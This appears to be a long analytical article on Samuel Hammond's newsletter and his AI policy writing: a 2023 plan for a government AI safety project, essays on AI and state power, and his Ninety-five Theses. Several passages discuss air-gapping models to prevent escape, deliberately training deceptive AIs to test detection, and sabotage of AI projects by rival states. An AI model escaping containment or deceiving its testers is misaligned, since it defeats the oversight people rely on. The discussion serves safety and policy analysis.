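# Second Best: Samuel Hammond's newsletter on AI and the state

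## The newsletter, its author, and the 2023 call for a Manhattan Project for AI safety

*Second Best* is a free Substack newsletter about artificial intelligence, government and economic policy. Its author, Samuel Hammond, is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington. The newsletter's central claim is that advanced AI will strain governments and other institutions before it produces a machine hostile to humanity, and that the strain is perhaps more certain. Hammond has made versions of this claim in a proposal for a government AI safety project, in essays on AI and the state, in a list of ninety-five theses, and in a case for Donald Trump that bears on the dispute over selling AI chips to China. The safety proposal came first, and it differs from the others in that Hammond took the threat of a hostile machine very seriously.

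Hammond is Canadian by birth, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *AGI and Institutional Disruption*. His Foundation for American Innovation staff biography, *Samuel Hammond* (2026), lists a graduate fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and a job as an economist for the Canadian government. He then ran social policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, where he worked on how social insurance can complement free markets. He next joined the Lincoln Network, later renamed the Foundation for American Innovation, as senior economist. He was its chief economist by February 2025, when he defended federal science funding before a House committee in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2025). He now also directs its AI policy work. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a mentor on its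 page *Samuel Hammond*.

The newsletter dates from about 2022. Reletter's *Second Best*, a directory entry from late 2026, lists it as four years old, with 58 issues. The entry also lists it as weekly, but 58 issues in four years is closer to one every three and a half weeks. Recent posts cover AI consciousness, whether language models reason, and a visit to the United Arab Emirates. The subtitle is "Imperfect takes with uncertain payoff", and Hammond's author line is "The world is second best, at best."

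"Second best" is a technical term in economics. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, recounts that Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theory in 1956, with encouragement from their colleague Harry Johnson. It holds that when an economy departs from the textbook conditions for efficiency in more than one place, repairing one departure while another remains may make people worse off. For example, if a monopolist owns a polluting factory, breaking up the monopoly lowers prices and raises output, but it also raises pollution, possibly by enough to outweigh the gain. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". Hammond's author line is a joke that works better if the reader knows the theorem, but it would be rash to read more doctrine into the title.

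His politics are easier to document. In 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen coined the term "state capacity libertarianism" for the view that markets work best alongside a strong and competent government. State capacity is a government's ability to do what it decides to do, such as collect taxes, enforce the law and deliver services. In a passage that Franklin quotes on the British site UnHerd, Cowen wrote that many of America's failures come from excess regulation, "but many others are failures of state capacity."

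Hammond (2020), in *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, gave three reasons why the idea was catching on. First, information technology was making governments and companies more powerful while also making revolts easier to organise, so a free society needed a state strong enough to keep order, with privacy protections built into its tools. Second, people who could hail a car with a few taps still had to queue and fill in forms by hand for a passport. Third, authority had become so scattered that almost anyone could block a new building and nobody could be blamed for it. As an example of state capacity, he cited Alberta, which set out in the 1950s to have no rats and succeeded, at a present cost of $377,000 a year. But he rejected the label. He argued that it was a contradiction because American libertarianism grew out of suspicion of the state, and he thought Cowen had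 described a kind of conservatism. The economists Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter doubted the premise, replying that the lack of rich countries with weak states may be survivorship bias.

### What Hammond proposed

A few terms recur in the debate that Hammond joined in 2023. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all such work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers and users intend. People who fear that this problem will go unsolved speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and it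 is often used as a rough measure of the model's capability.

Hammond made his proposal in Politico in May 2023, two months after the frontier lab OpenAI released GPT-4, and expanded it on *Second Best* the following week. The detail is in the longer text, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He gave the project five functions:

1. It would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and damp down the race between them.
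2. It would speed up the building of government-owned data centres with an "air gap", a deliberate disconnection from outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet.
3. It would compel the companies to work together on safety and alignment, and to train and test risky models inside those secure facilities.
4. It would give academics and other outside scientists testbeds for studying the insides of large models.
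5. It would provide a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own use, which would protect sensitive data and act as a hedge against corporate power.

Hammond wanted the coordination to be compulsory, through a joint venture under officials in the Energy Department or another civilian agency, rather than another White House meeting over "tea and biscuits." The officials would first sort AI research into tiers, modeled on the safety levels for biological laboratories.

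| Tier | Work it covers | What a company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work that uses or extends existing large models, including nearly all commercial products | Carry on undisturbed |
| Orange | Medium-risk work, such as models incrementally more powerful than GPT-4 | Proceed after disclosing its plans in confidence, with safety tests and outside audits, and without publishing the model's weights (its trained parameters) |
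| Red | High-risk work, including the largest training runs | Work only in secure government data centres, under official oversight |

The disclosure rules would bind every AI company under American jurisdiction, including those outside the joint venture.

Unlike most safety proposals, Hammond's plan called for the government to build more powerful models than industry would, including some that officials had reason to think dangerous. Companies train models they can sell, which leaves many possible kinds of model unexplored. The government could pay for training runs that made no commercial sense and learn what such models can do years before they became cheap enough for the market. It could also run experiments too risky for a private firm, such as deliberately training AIs to be bad in order to study how they fail, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had suggested.

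Hammond's figures made the cost of such a project look small. He put the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's dollars, which he said was a sixth of what the United States lost to unemployment insurance fraud during Covid. He put GPT-4's training cost at no more than $200 million, so $24 billion would have been enough to train it at least 120 times.

Some of the money was for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The Foundation for American Innovation essay cites an experiment in which OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Of 307,200 neurons, only about 1,000 received explanations that accounted for at least 80 percent of their behaviour, and most of those were uninteresting. The interesting neurons tended to have several functions at once. One remedy is to train models that are easier to interpret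 but perform less well, and no company was eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an inferior product. This is a good example of market failure, and it doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

Hammond used the Manhattan Project analogy to distinguish himself from those who wanted a pause. He wrote that the wartime project tried to master atomic weapons rather than slow them down. He argued that training costs would keep falling and that only an implausible worldwide crackdown would prevent AGI. He thought licensing would be worse than useless because criminals would keep using models already available, while honest open-source developers would bear the burden. He also expected the industries with the most to lose from AI to capture the regulator and make it focus on music royalties.

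His own red tier is nevertheless a strict licence. A company could train a large enough model only on government premises and under government supervision. When the journalist Robert Wright debated him that month, the programme for Wright (2023), in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, summed up one of Hammond's positions as letting a thousand GPT-4 plug-ins bloom, "but not GPT-5". Unlike a pause, the red tier lets research past the line continue, under public control. A private lab with a successor model half planned might have seen little difference.

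### Finding danger or making it

Hammond acknowledged that a government lab pushing models to their limit might itself produce the runaway superintelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about alignment, had long predicted. He replied that if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, either we're "dead anyway" or the project will turn up solid evidence for shutting the whole enterprise down. He thought it better to find out under controlled conditions.

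This leaves out a middle case, in which alignment is hard but solvable given some number of extra years. If industry would have taken those years to reach a dangerous model because nobody would fund one sooner, a government that funds one now takes away the time safety researchers needed. The purpose of the scheme was to reach such models years early. Hammond compared the red tier to "gain of function" research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Critics of that research object that it may cause the outbreak it is meant to prevent.

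A laboratory also cannot test everything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, considers what happens once AI systems carry out AI research without people, each generation designing the next. Nobody can run the later stages of that process repeatedly at full scale without risking the disaster under study. An air gap helps against a model that copies itself over a network, but not against an insider who tampers with the model or a spy who steals it.

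Much of what Hammond wanted to learn does not require record-size models, though. Researchers can train a modest model to deceive and then see whether their tests catch it, and they can study a mid-sized network neuron by neuron. That part of the plan would probably have revealed more danger than it created. The case for building larger models than industry had is much weaker, since it holds only if industry was about to build them anyway.

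The tiers have a different trouble, which is that nobody in 2023 could say how dangerous a model would be before training it. A biologist assigns a safety level to an organism whose habits are known, whereas a training run produces something new. Hammond conceded as much: understanding of how AI might go rogue was "immature at best", and the risk profile of each tier would have to come out of negotiation with experts. In the meantime a limit on training compute could stand in, and officials would lower it whenever someone found a more efficient way to train. (Whether such limits make good law is a question his later writing reopened.)

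Compute is a respectable measure of capability. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. But capability is only part of risk, and here the Manhattan Project analogy weakens Hammond's case. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million, physicists calculated that the real chance was lower, and the test went ahead. Hammond's project had no such number and no way to calculate one. Officials could have started with a cautious line and moved it as they learned, roughly as he imagined, but to separate orange from red they would have relied on knowledge that only the red laboratories could supply. The phrase "incrementally more powerful than GPT-4" is also out of date. Every leading commercial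 model is now far more powerful than GPT-4, so the phrase, read literally, would put the entire frontier industry in orange or red.

### The other Manhattan Projects

Others also used the analogy. Three days after Hammond's longer essay appeared, Salon (2023) ran a call for a "San Francisco Project" that would gather the best minds of a generation to solve the technical problem of safe AI. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, applied the analogy to a race for AGI rather than to safety. MeriTalk reported that the top item among the commission's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Two of the commissioners made the case to Axios (2025) for reaching AGI first. A column in the Las Vegas Review-Journal agreed with the commission but asked that the project give priority to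 alignment research.

Hammond has taken care to distinguish his proposal from the commission's. When an interviewer in 2025 credited him with a Manhattan Project for AI, he corrected the title to a Manhattan Project for AI *safety*. In that conversation, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, he said that a secret federal site building AGI would be "very dangerous" and also slow, because companies would move much faster than the Department of Defense. His project is meant to test models and the commission's is meant to win, but the buildings would look much the same. Hammond's 2023 plan included top-secret, air-gapped government data centres where officials and companies would train the most powerful models in existence.

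That likeness matters because the best-known attack on the commission's idea depends on how the project would look to a rival. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned that an AI Manhattan Project could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). Hendrycks told Lawfare that the previous year's proposal was part of the background.

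Hendrycks and two colleagues picture the project as a compound in the American desert, packed with chips and staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Satellites would find it easily. If the project succeeded, China would face a rival able to dictate terms, and if it failed, China would face a machine that nobody controlled. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so Beijing would not wait for the result. It could bribe or blackmail insiders, corrupt the training run, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the site. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect rival powers to hold one another back by threatening such sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.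 Their chart of possible outcomes for an American project shows extreme escalation as the typical result.

The charge that the project seeks a monopoly of power does not apply to Hammond, who hoped that American rules would grow into an international agency, as the International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of a 1946 report with roots in the Manhattan Project. Like Hammond, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. Their argument about sabotage does apply to his proposal, since Chinese intelligence would have only Washington's word that a secret facility training the world's largest models was meant for safety. They want states to open such sites to inspection, while Hammond wanted the most advanced ones closed. The problem of insiders also applies in full to his proposal, as does the risk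 of losing control if its researchers ever let models improve themselves.

In his defence, the same argument counts against leaving matters to the companies. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". If a rival power would sabotage a government laboratory on the verge of superintelligence, it has much the same reason to sabotage a private one.

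### What became of the plan and the forecast

The federal government has taken up parts of the five functions, mostly in voluntary form. The closest thing to a coordinating body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was set up in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the labs. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which covers some of the testbed function by giving academics computing time, but not access to the labs' best models. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, aims to build a computing platform for AI in science, somewhat like Hammond's government cloud. None of these programmes requires companies to train dangerous models in secure government facilities, which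 was the central requirement of Hammond's plan.

The phrase "Manhattan Project" has caught on more than Hammond's proposal has. The Energy Department has used social media to call for a "new Manhattan Project", meaning an effort to win the AI race. *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, published in Common Dreams, replied that the original is a warning about what happens when the state conscripts science and secrecy replaces open inquiry. That objection could also be made against Hammond's version. The wartime scientists began because they feared a German bomb, but they tested their own two months after Germany surrendered. A laboratory founded to study dangerous AI could also continue after its original purpose had gone, especially once it owned the most powerful models in the world.

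Hammond based the plan's urgency on a forecast. He wrote that in 2021 users of the prediction site Metaculus had expected "weak" AGI around 2040, and that by May 2023 they expected it in 2026. He described weak AGI as a single system able to compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks. At the end of 2026, the newer forecast looks close to right, and planning around 2040 looks like a mistake. The strongest public models work for long stretches without supervision and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities remain uneven, so it is still arguable whether they can compete on "most tasks." The commission's definition of AGI is stricter, requiring at least human level in every cognitive domain, and no public model meets it. The second half of the forecast was that robots would match most people about five years later, which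 would be 2031.

Hammond's plan needed the government to see further ahead than industry for a few billion dollars. He was right about the date, but that did not help the plan. The frontier labs now spend more than he had in mind, and they have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the companies have the early look at what is coming that he wanted the government to have.

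## "AI and Leviathan": how AI could weaken or harden the state

Three months after the Manhattan Project proposal, Hammond turned to a danger that would remain even if the project succeeded. If every AI system did exactly what its user asked, ordinary people and companies would have powers that only intelligence agencies had before, and governments would have to keep order among them. Hammond worked through the consequences in three essays, published between 23 August and 11 September 2023 and collected as *AI and Leviathan* (2023) on the site of his employer, the Foundation for American Innovation. The title comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to an overwhelming sovereign, the Leviathan.

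### The x-ray glasses

Part I opens with a thought experiment. Cheap glasses go on sale that look ordinary but let the wearer see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs. A wearer might spot a lump on a friend's thyroid and catch a cancer early. But a society whose privacy relied on blocking visible light would lose that privacy overnight, without anyone breaking into anything. Hammond sees three possible responses. People could change their norms and get used to nudity, or they could adapt with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the state could ban the glasses, inspect everyone's eyewear and punish offenders.

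Hammond rules out a general agreement not to wear the glasses, because the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gains by wearing them whatever everyone else does, and nobody can tell who is cheating. Everyone ends up with the glasses, including people who would prefer a world without them. The argument works for tools that are cheap and easy to hide, but it is weaker for the largest AI models, which need conspicuous data centres. Hammond later told the Center for Humane Technology that so few organisations can build such systems that they should, in theory, be able to coordinate.

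The glasses are close to existing technology. Researchers have used AI to reconstruct people's body positions from disturbances in a room's WiFi signals, and other systems can identify people by their gait or tell what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

Hammond expects dangerous misuse to be rare, but he thinks a few cases are enough to change the rules for everyone. In 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, letters containing anthrax killed five more, and a man tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight. The United States responded with the Patriot Act, new surveillance and much stricter airport checks, which stayed in place after the fear subsided. Hammond considers this an overreaction, and he cites an estimate that the fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. He compares it to the peanut bans in many shared spaces, when fewer than 2 percent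 of Americans have a peanut allergy. If AI makes small groups dangerous everywhere, parks and shops may come to operate like airports. This is the strongest argument in the essays because it requires only a few frightening incidents and a public that wants protection, without superintelligence or much actual harm.

Hammond sees two ways for a liberal democracy to fail from there. It could become what he calls the AI Leviathan, a state that keeps order through pervasive AI surveillance. Or it could be unable to keep up and break apart, while new organisations built around AI take over protecting people. He was partly warning friends in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose online movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible. He shared many of the movement's hopes, but some accelerationists wanted to publish every powerful model immediately. He argued that if attackers could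 use those models before defenders had adapted, the result might be the surveillance state that accelerationists feared.

### Does cheaper monitoring make a bigger state?

In Part II of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond applies Ronald Coase's theory of the firm to governments. Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist because of transaction costs, the expense of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking the work. Where these costs are high, hiring and supervising people is cheaper than buying the same work by contract. Similarly, taxing a factory's pollution is cheaper than having its neighbours, who may number in the thousands, bargain with the owner. If AI agents could find the parties, strike the bargain and watch for cheating at almost no cost, the government would have less reason to step in.

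However, the theory does not settle whether AI will make organisations smaller or larger. AI lowers the cost of dealing with strangers, which favours small organisations, and the cost of supervising subordinates, which favours large ones. Coase noted that most inventions lower both costs, so the effect on firm size depends on which cost falls more.

For historical evidence, Hammond cites a study of the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who used the fact that railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times. According to Hammond, they found that the bureaucracy grew largely because politicians became able to monitor distant officials. Where monitoring was difficult, the state stayed small and relied on personal trust. On this evidence alone, one would expect AI to enlarge the state. Hammond left the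 question open. In his account, regulators might write extremely detailed rules, or compliance might become so automatic that agencies would need far fewer people.

AI could weaken and harden the state at the same time, because a government can shrink its staff and still tighten its control. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives an example. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall its self-driving software because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers do this all the time at empty junctions, and the police mostly let them. Software makes every rolling stop visible to the regulator, so a law that the police had always enforced with discretion became absolute, without any extra traffic officers.

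Hammond nevertheless expected AI to weaken government on net, relative to the rest of society, in liberal democracies. He thought AI would spread faster through companies than through agencies, and that constitutions would push the most intrusive monitoring into private hands. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would let a defendant refuse the test, but an employer could run it on a secret recording of an employee. The federal law against compulsory polygraphs at work would be very hard to enforce.

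The constitutional argument doesn't fully account for how easily a government can use the data companies collect. American agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers, and courts can order firms to hand over records. An AI Leviathan might therefore grow through private monitoring, even in a country whose constitution forbids one.

Hammond instead wants a place in the "narrow corridor", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's term for the balance between state and society in which liberty survives. The state is strong enough to protect people, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Hammond contrasts Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both are decentralised and have mountains and clans, but Switzerland's 26 cantons sit inside a dependable legal order, while the Afghan state's weakness gave the Taliban an opening to supply order. Hammond was an anarchist in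 his teens, but gave it up when he concluded that small competing jurisdictions would be conquered or merged back into large states.

### The default path and its dates

Part III of the Foundation for American Innovation series describes a government that changes slowly or not at all, retreating to a few core tasks while companies take over the rest. Hammond calls this the techno-feudalist timeline. His model is the airport, a small surveillance state that people enter by choice. People also accept conditions from casinos, homeowners' associations and employers that would seem draconian coming from a government, because they can leave. As AI makes private schools, security and arbitration cheaper and better, he expects people to abandon the public versions.

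Hammond's example is the taxi. Cities used to license cabs, and the service was poor. Then smartphones let riders and drivers find each other directly, and ratings partly replaced licences. By Hammond's figures, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to private platforms.

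The old taxi trade did collapse, but New York is a poor example of the state losing control. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses ride-hailing drivers as well. The rules lagged behind the platforms for several years, but in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles, and the commission set minimum pay for drivers.

Hammond then put dates on the default path.

| Years | What Hammond's scenario has happening |
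|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | Most online content is synthetic. AI automates much routine office work. Weakly agentic AIs spread as malware, and countries rush to nationalise computing. |
| 2028–2031 | AGI becomes possible by 2029 and job losses mount. Washington regulates frontier labs, whose largest models prove controllable. |
| 2032–2035 | Three people can found a multi-billion-dollar company. AI-assisted lawsuits and tax schemes swamp the courts and the tax authority. |
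| 2036–2039 | Factories turn out general-purpose robots. Families leave public schools, and neighbourhoods run their own surveillance. |
| 2040–2045 | America is an archipelago of private cities amid large lawless areas. |

The scenario ends in Solano County, by then a free city for AI engineers, who have trained a superintelligence and are about to switch it on. Nobody can stop them anymore. The essays return here to the concerns of the Manhattan Project proposal. An early, fairly harmless generation of AI may wreck the institutions people would need to control a later, more dangerous one.

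Hammond promised a Part IV about the better outcome, in which institutions adapt and produce a "constrained AI Leviathan". That part seems never to have appeared, so the series covers failure in more detail than success. Part II has a sentence or two on the remedy, which is for governments to adopt AI tools, give up functions that AI makes obsolete and work out a new social contract.

### The first entries against events

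The period from 2024 to 2027 has a year left to run, and so far Hammond has done better on security than on economics.

Hammond predicted that the vast majority of online content would be synthetic by now. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that machines were writing about half of new web articles, and that the share had levelled off. That is a huge change in three years, but it falls short of the forecast, and the estimate covers only articles. Hammond also expected the news media and Hollywood to be the first to turn against AI, and publishers and film studios have sued AI companies over copyright.

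Hammond looks right about the trend in cyberattacks but wrong about its cause. He had imagined semi-independent programs leaking onto the internet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in 2025 that AI would make attacks more frequent and intense, but largely by improving techniques that human attackers already use. The rush to nationalise computing has not come either, and private companies are building most of the world's large data centres.

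Hammond expected the effect on office work to resemble the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s. Companies now use language models very widely, with real gains on particular tasks. Bullock and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 750 management consultants. AI help raised task completion by 12.2 percent and improved the quality of the work, though it could make results worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities. But the overall effect has started more slowly than Hammond's scenario implied. In early 2025, Bullock and colleagues thought that much of AI's benefit might not show in GDP figures yet, and they noted that employers' restrictions and a lack of training often held workers back.

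Government reform is the hardest entry to score because Hammond's scenario assumed there would be almost none. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in 2025, was the kind of body he had thought reform would require, one free of the usual political constraints. In June 2025 he described the results to the Center for Humane Technology as a "huge mixed bag." He said DOGE had largely served to re-establish presidential control over the bureaucracy, while less visible staff worked on modernisation. A friend of his at the Department of Health and Human Services was still trying to make it possible for employees to send each other files, which left the department far from using AI to keep up with others.

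### How much the printing press proves

The essays rely heavily on one comparison, between AI and the printing press, which Hammond holds responsible for much of the English Civil War. He starts from the assumption that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising. Printing let religious dissenters find one another and organise, and it made everyone more aware of neighbours who thought differently.

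The press was about two centuries old by then. Hammond replies that the date of invention matters less than when printed output took off, which he places around the time of the war. This is reasonable, but it makes the comparison much less useful for forecasting. If a technology can circulate for 200 years before it brings down a king, its arrival is little help in predicting when institutions will break.

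Hammond also gets the dates of the censorship wrong. In Part I he says Parliament's controls over printing all but collapsed in 1643, but in the interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast he puts the collapse around 1634, some five years before the war. In fact, Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, which had policed printing, in 1641. War followed in 1642, and Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. This order means that the political crisis did at least as much to free the press as the free press did to cause the crisis.

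The Arab Spring is better evidence because it is recent and a closer parallel. The internet exposed corruption and gave people a way to organise against it, and weak governments in Tunisia and Egypt fell within weeks. China's leaders studied those revolts and tightened their control of the internet. Whether the technology broke a state or hardened it thus depended largely on how strong the state was to begin with. This fits the idea of a corridor with a danger on each side, but it does not support any particular date.

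### Why the government should be slower than everyone else

The state loses ground only if it adopts AI more slowly than the people it governs. Hammond has plenty of evidence that the American government is slow. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the IRS still runs on a Kennedy-era system written in assembly code, and that the core administrative laws date from the 1940s. Since the 1970s, agencies have increasingly relied on explicit procedure, which gives opponents many chances to sue. Unlike a company, the federal government has no competitor to replace it if it fails to adapt.

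His interviewer, Gus Docker, reasonably objected that a bureaucracy full of written procedures should be an easy place to install AI, since a procedure is rather like an algorithm. Hammond answered that procedures preserve what worked in the past, and that there is often no procedure for changing them. Yet earlier in the same conversation he had argued that AI would spread quickly because it could take a worker's place without anyone having to redesign the work. He joked that AGI would probably arrive while some offices were still using fax machines. If AI can replace workers this way at an insurance company, it ought to be able to do so at a benefits office.

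The two claims fit together only if the obstacle in government is legal. Hammond's example of the Food and Drug Administration suggests that it is. Even if all its officials had AI assistants, a new drug would still need three phases of human trials, because Congress wrote them into law. But the same laws bind drug companies. Hammond expects ordinary rules in health care, finance and education to slow AI down more than any AI law will. He also predicts that private services will displace public ones in those sectors. Ride-hailing companies got round this problem by operating first and arguing with regulators afterwards, which is harder to do with an unapproved medicine.

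The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view, that AI spreads slowly everywhere. They set it out in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), a general account of AI rather than a reply to Hammond. They distinguish what AI systems can do from how fast organisations adopt them, and they expect adoption to take decades. They cite electricity as a precedent, since factories gained little from it until owners rebuilt them around electric motors, which took about 40 years. If AI follows that pattern, courts and agencies will have time to adjust, and the sensible policy is to make institutions more resilient.

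Hammond disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether organisations must be restructured to benefit from AI. He thinks a general enough system can learn a job by watching someone do it. But in a later paper, Bullock and colleagues, including Hammond, accept that there is a considerable lag between what AI can do in tests and its effect on society, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They describe a tax department whose new AI model correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was still slow and inconsistent in acting because it had no clear process for dealing with the results.

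Criminals may adopt AI for cyberattacks within months, while hospitals may take decades to adopt it, because criminals have no procurement rules to follow, no old computer systems to protect and no duty to explain mistakes. In that case, the frightening incidents of Part I would happen well before the private cities of Part III appear.

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, interviewed Hammond about the essays and put further difficulties on the agenda. One was public choice theory, the study of how officials and interest groups use government for their own ends. Taxi owners, doctors and lawyers all have reason to get AI rivals banned, and they are good at lobbying. In Hammond's scenario, such groups fight and lose, largely because the alternatives are so much better, as they were with ride-hailing. Another item was "Collapse as a feature, not a bug". If private services really are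 better, it is not obvious why anyone should regret losing the public ones. The end of Part III offers an answer, which is that a country of contented private cities has nobody to stop the engineers in Solano County.

### What the essays led to

The series soon reached quite different audiences. In October 2023 alone, Hammond discussed its themes on the Future of Life Institute's podcast about AI risk (*Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption*, 2023), on the economics programme Macro Musings (2023), and with the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, a conservative educational group (*Samuel Hammond on Artificial Intelligence, Techno-Leviathan, and Human Nature*, 2023). BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, uses Part I in its teaching.

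The most substantial result is the paper of March 2025, which Hammond wrote with Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind. Bullock and colleagues keep the corridor, along with Acemoglu and Robinson's own names for the dangers on either side of it, the "despotic Leviathan" and the "absent Leviathan". They drop Hammond's earlier judgement that liberal governments will probably weaken, and treat both dangers as open. By AGI they mean a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults over a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they expect it to change government through three channels:

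- **Decisions inside agencies.** Officials would hand over tasks that now require judgement. This could make government fairer. American tax audits fall heavily on poor families who claim a particular credit, in part because their returns are simple enough for a crude program to check, and a more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich.
- **The structure of agencies.** Discretion would move from many officials to one central system. The public would get more consistent decisions, but very few people might end up controlling them.
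- **Democratic feedback.** Citizens might have "digital twins", AI models of their political preferences, which could respond to proposals on their behalf. Whoever could tamper with the twins could tamper with the result.

The second channel is the most worrying. A despotic order has always needed thousands of officials to carry it out, some of whom might refuse or delay. The paper expresses doubt that AI agents would have the same loyalties as human officials, and a central system that obeyed every instruction would remove this check on despotic power.

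Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an agency learn one fact from a dataset without seeing the rest. They also want research into how models reach decisions, human oversight of automated agencies, new channels for public participation, and small local trials before any national rollout. Their best example of the kind of institution they want is Community Notes on X, where a correction gains prominence when users who normally disagree both find it helpful, and where anyone can inspect the algorithm. Most of these measures restrain a strong state, and the paper proposes much less for a state that is losing its authority, the outcome Hammond had thought more likely.

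In his conversation with the Center for Humane Technology that June, Hammond said more frankly that "some kind of surveillance state probably is going to be inevitable" and that the question was how to limit and govern it. Daniel Barcay, one of the hosts, objected that calling such changes a package deal leaves out people's power to choose. Hammond compared the position to surfing, where skill matters only when there is a wave. He wanted stricter oversight of the AI labs and a "jubilee" on existing regulation in most other sectors.

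By 2026 Hammond was looking abroad for models. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed Estonia's digital government, which had also been the hopeful case in his 2023 scenario. He also presented the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government after scarcity, though in 2023 he had put Gulf monarchies in the same category as Chinese-style police states. When the interviewer asked about the Emirates' guest workers, Hammond replied that conditions there were better than in some neighbouring countries. A listener objected that the Emirates were probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a militia that had massacred civilians in Sudan, and that this made them a far bleaker model. The Emirates also do not fit the narrow corridor, which requires a society strong enough to restrain its rulers.

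## "Ninety-five Theses on AI" and the replies to it

The Leviathan essays proposed few remedies. Hammond came closer to a programme in the spring of 2024 with "Ninety-five Theses on AI", a list modelled on Martin Luther's. Most of the theses are a single sentence, and Hammond gives arguments for very few of them. The version hosted by the Foundation for American Innovation divides them into ten groups.

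| Group | Theses | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| I | 8 | Government should oversee the labs that are trying to build AGI |
| II | 11 | Most other proposals for AI regulation are misconceived or premature |
| III | 8 | AI progress is speeding up |
| IV | 12 | The argument over open source is mostly a distraction |
| V | 13 | "Accelerate or decelerate" is a false choice |
| VI | 9 | The spread of AI is inevitable, but superintelligence isn't |
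| VII | 7 | Technological transitions bring changes of regime |
| VIII | 10 | New institutions come as a package |
| IX | 10 | Dismissing AGI risk as "sci-fi" is a failure of imagination |
| X | 7 | Biology is an information technology |

The policy is mostly in groups I, II and VI. Hammond expects AI to spread through the economy whatever anyone decides, but he calls a unified superintelligence "an ideological goal, not a fait accompli." In his account only two or three American companies are racing to build one, and they have a good deal of freedom over what they do next. He thinks it would be dangerous even if alignment turned out to be easy, because anything that powerful threatens the state's position as the highest authority. People could use advanced AI to cure diseases or solve fusion without it. So the government should watch those few companies closely and clear away the older laws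 that hold AI back almost everywhere else. (Groups VII and VIII compress the Leviathan essays.)

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and answered all 95 theses, agreed that superintelligence was not inevitable. But he thought it would be extremely difficult to avoid entirely, and he wondered how long the leading companies would remain free to decline it as the pressure on them grew. Events since then support his doubt, because the best Chinese models are now only some months behind the American ones, and the American companies would soon lose their lead if they stopped. Avoiding superintelligence would require an agreement that includes China, which is much harder to get than restraint by three firms in California.

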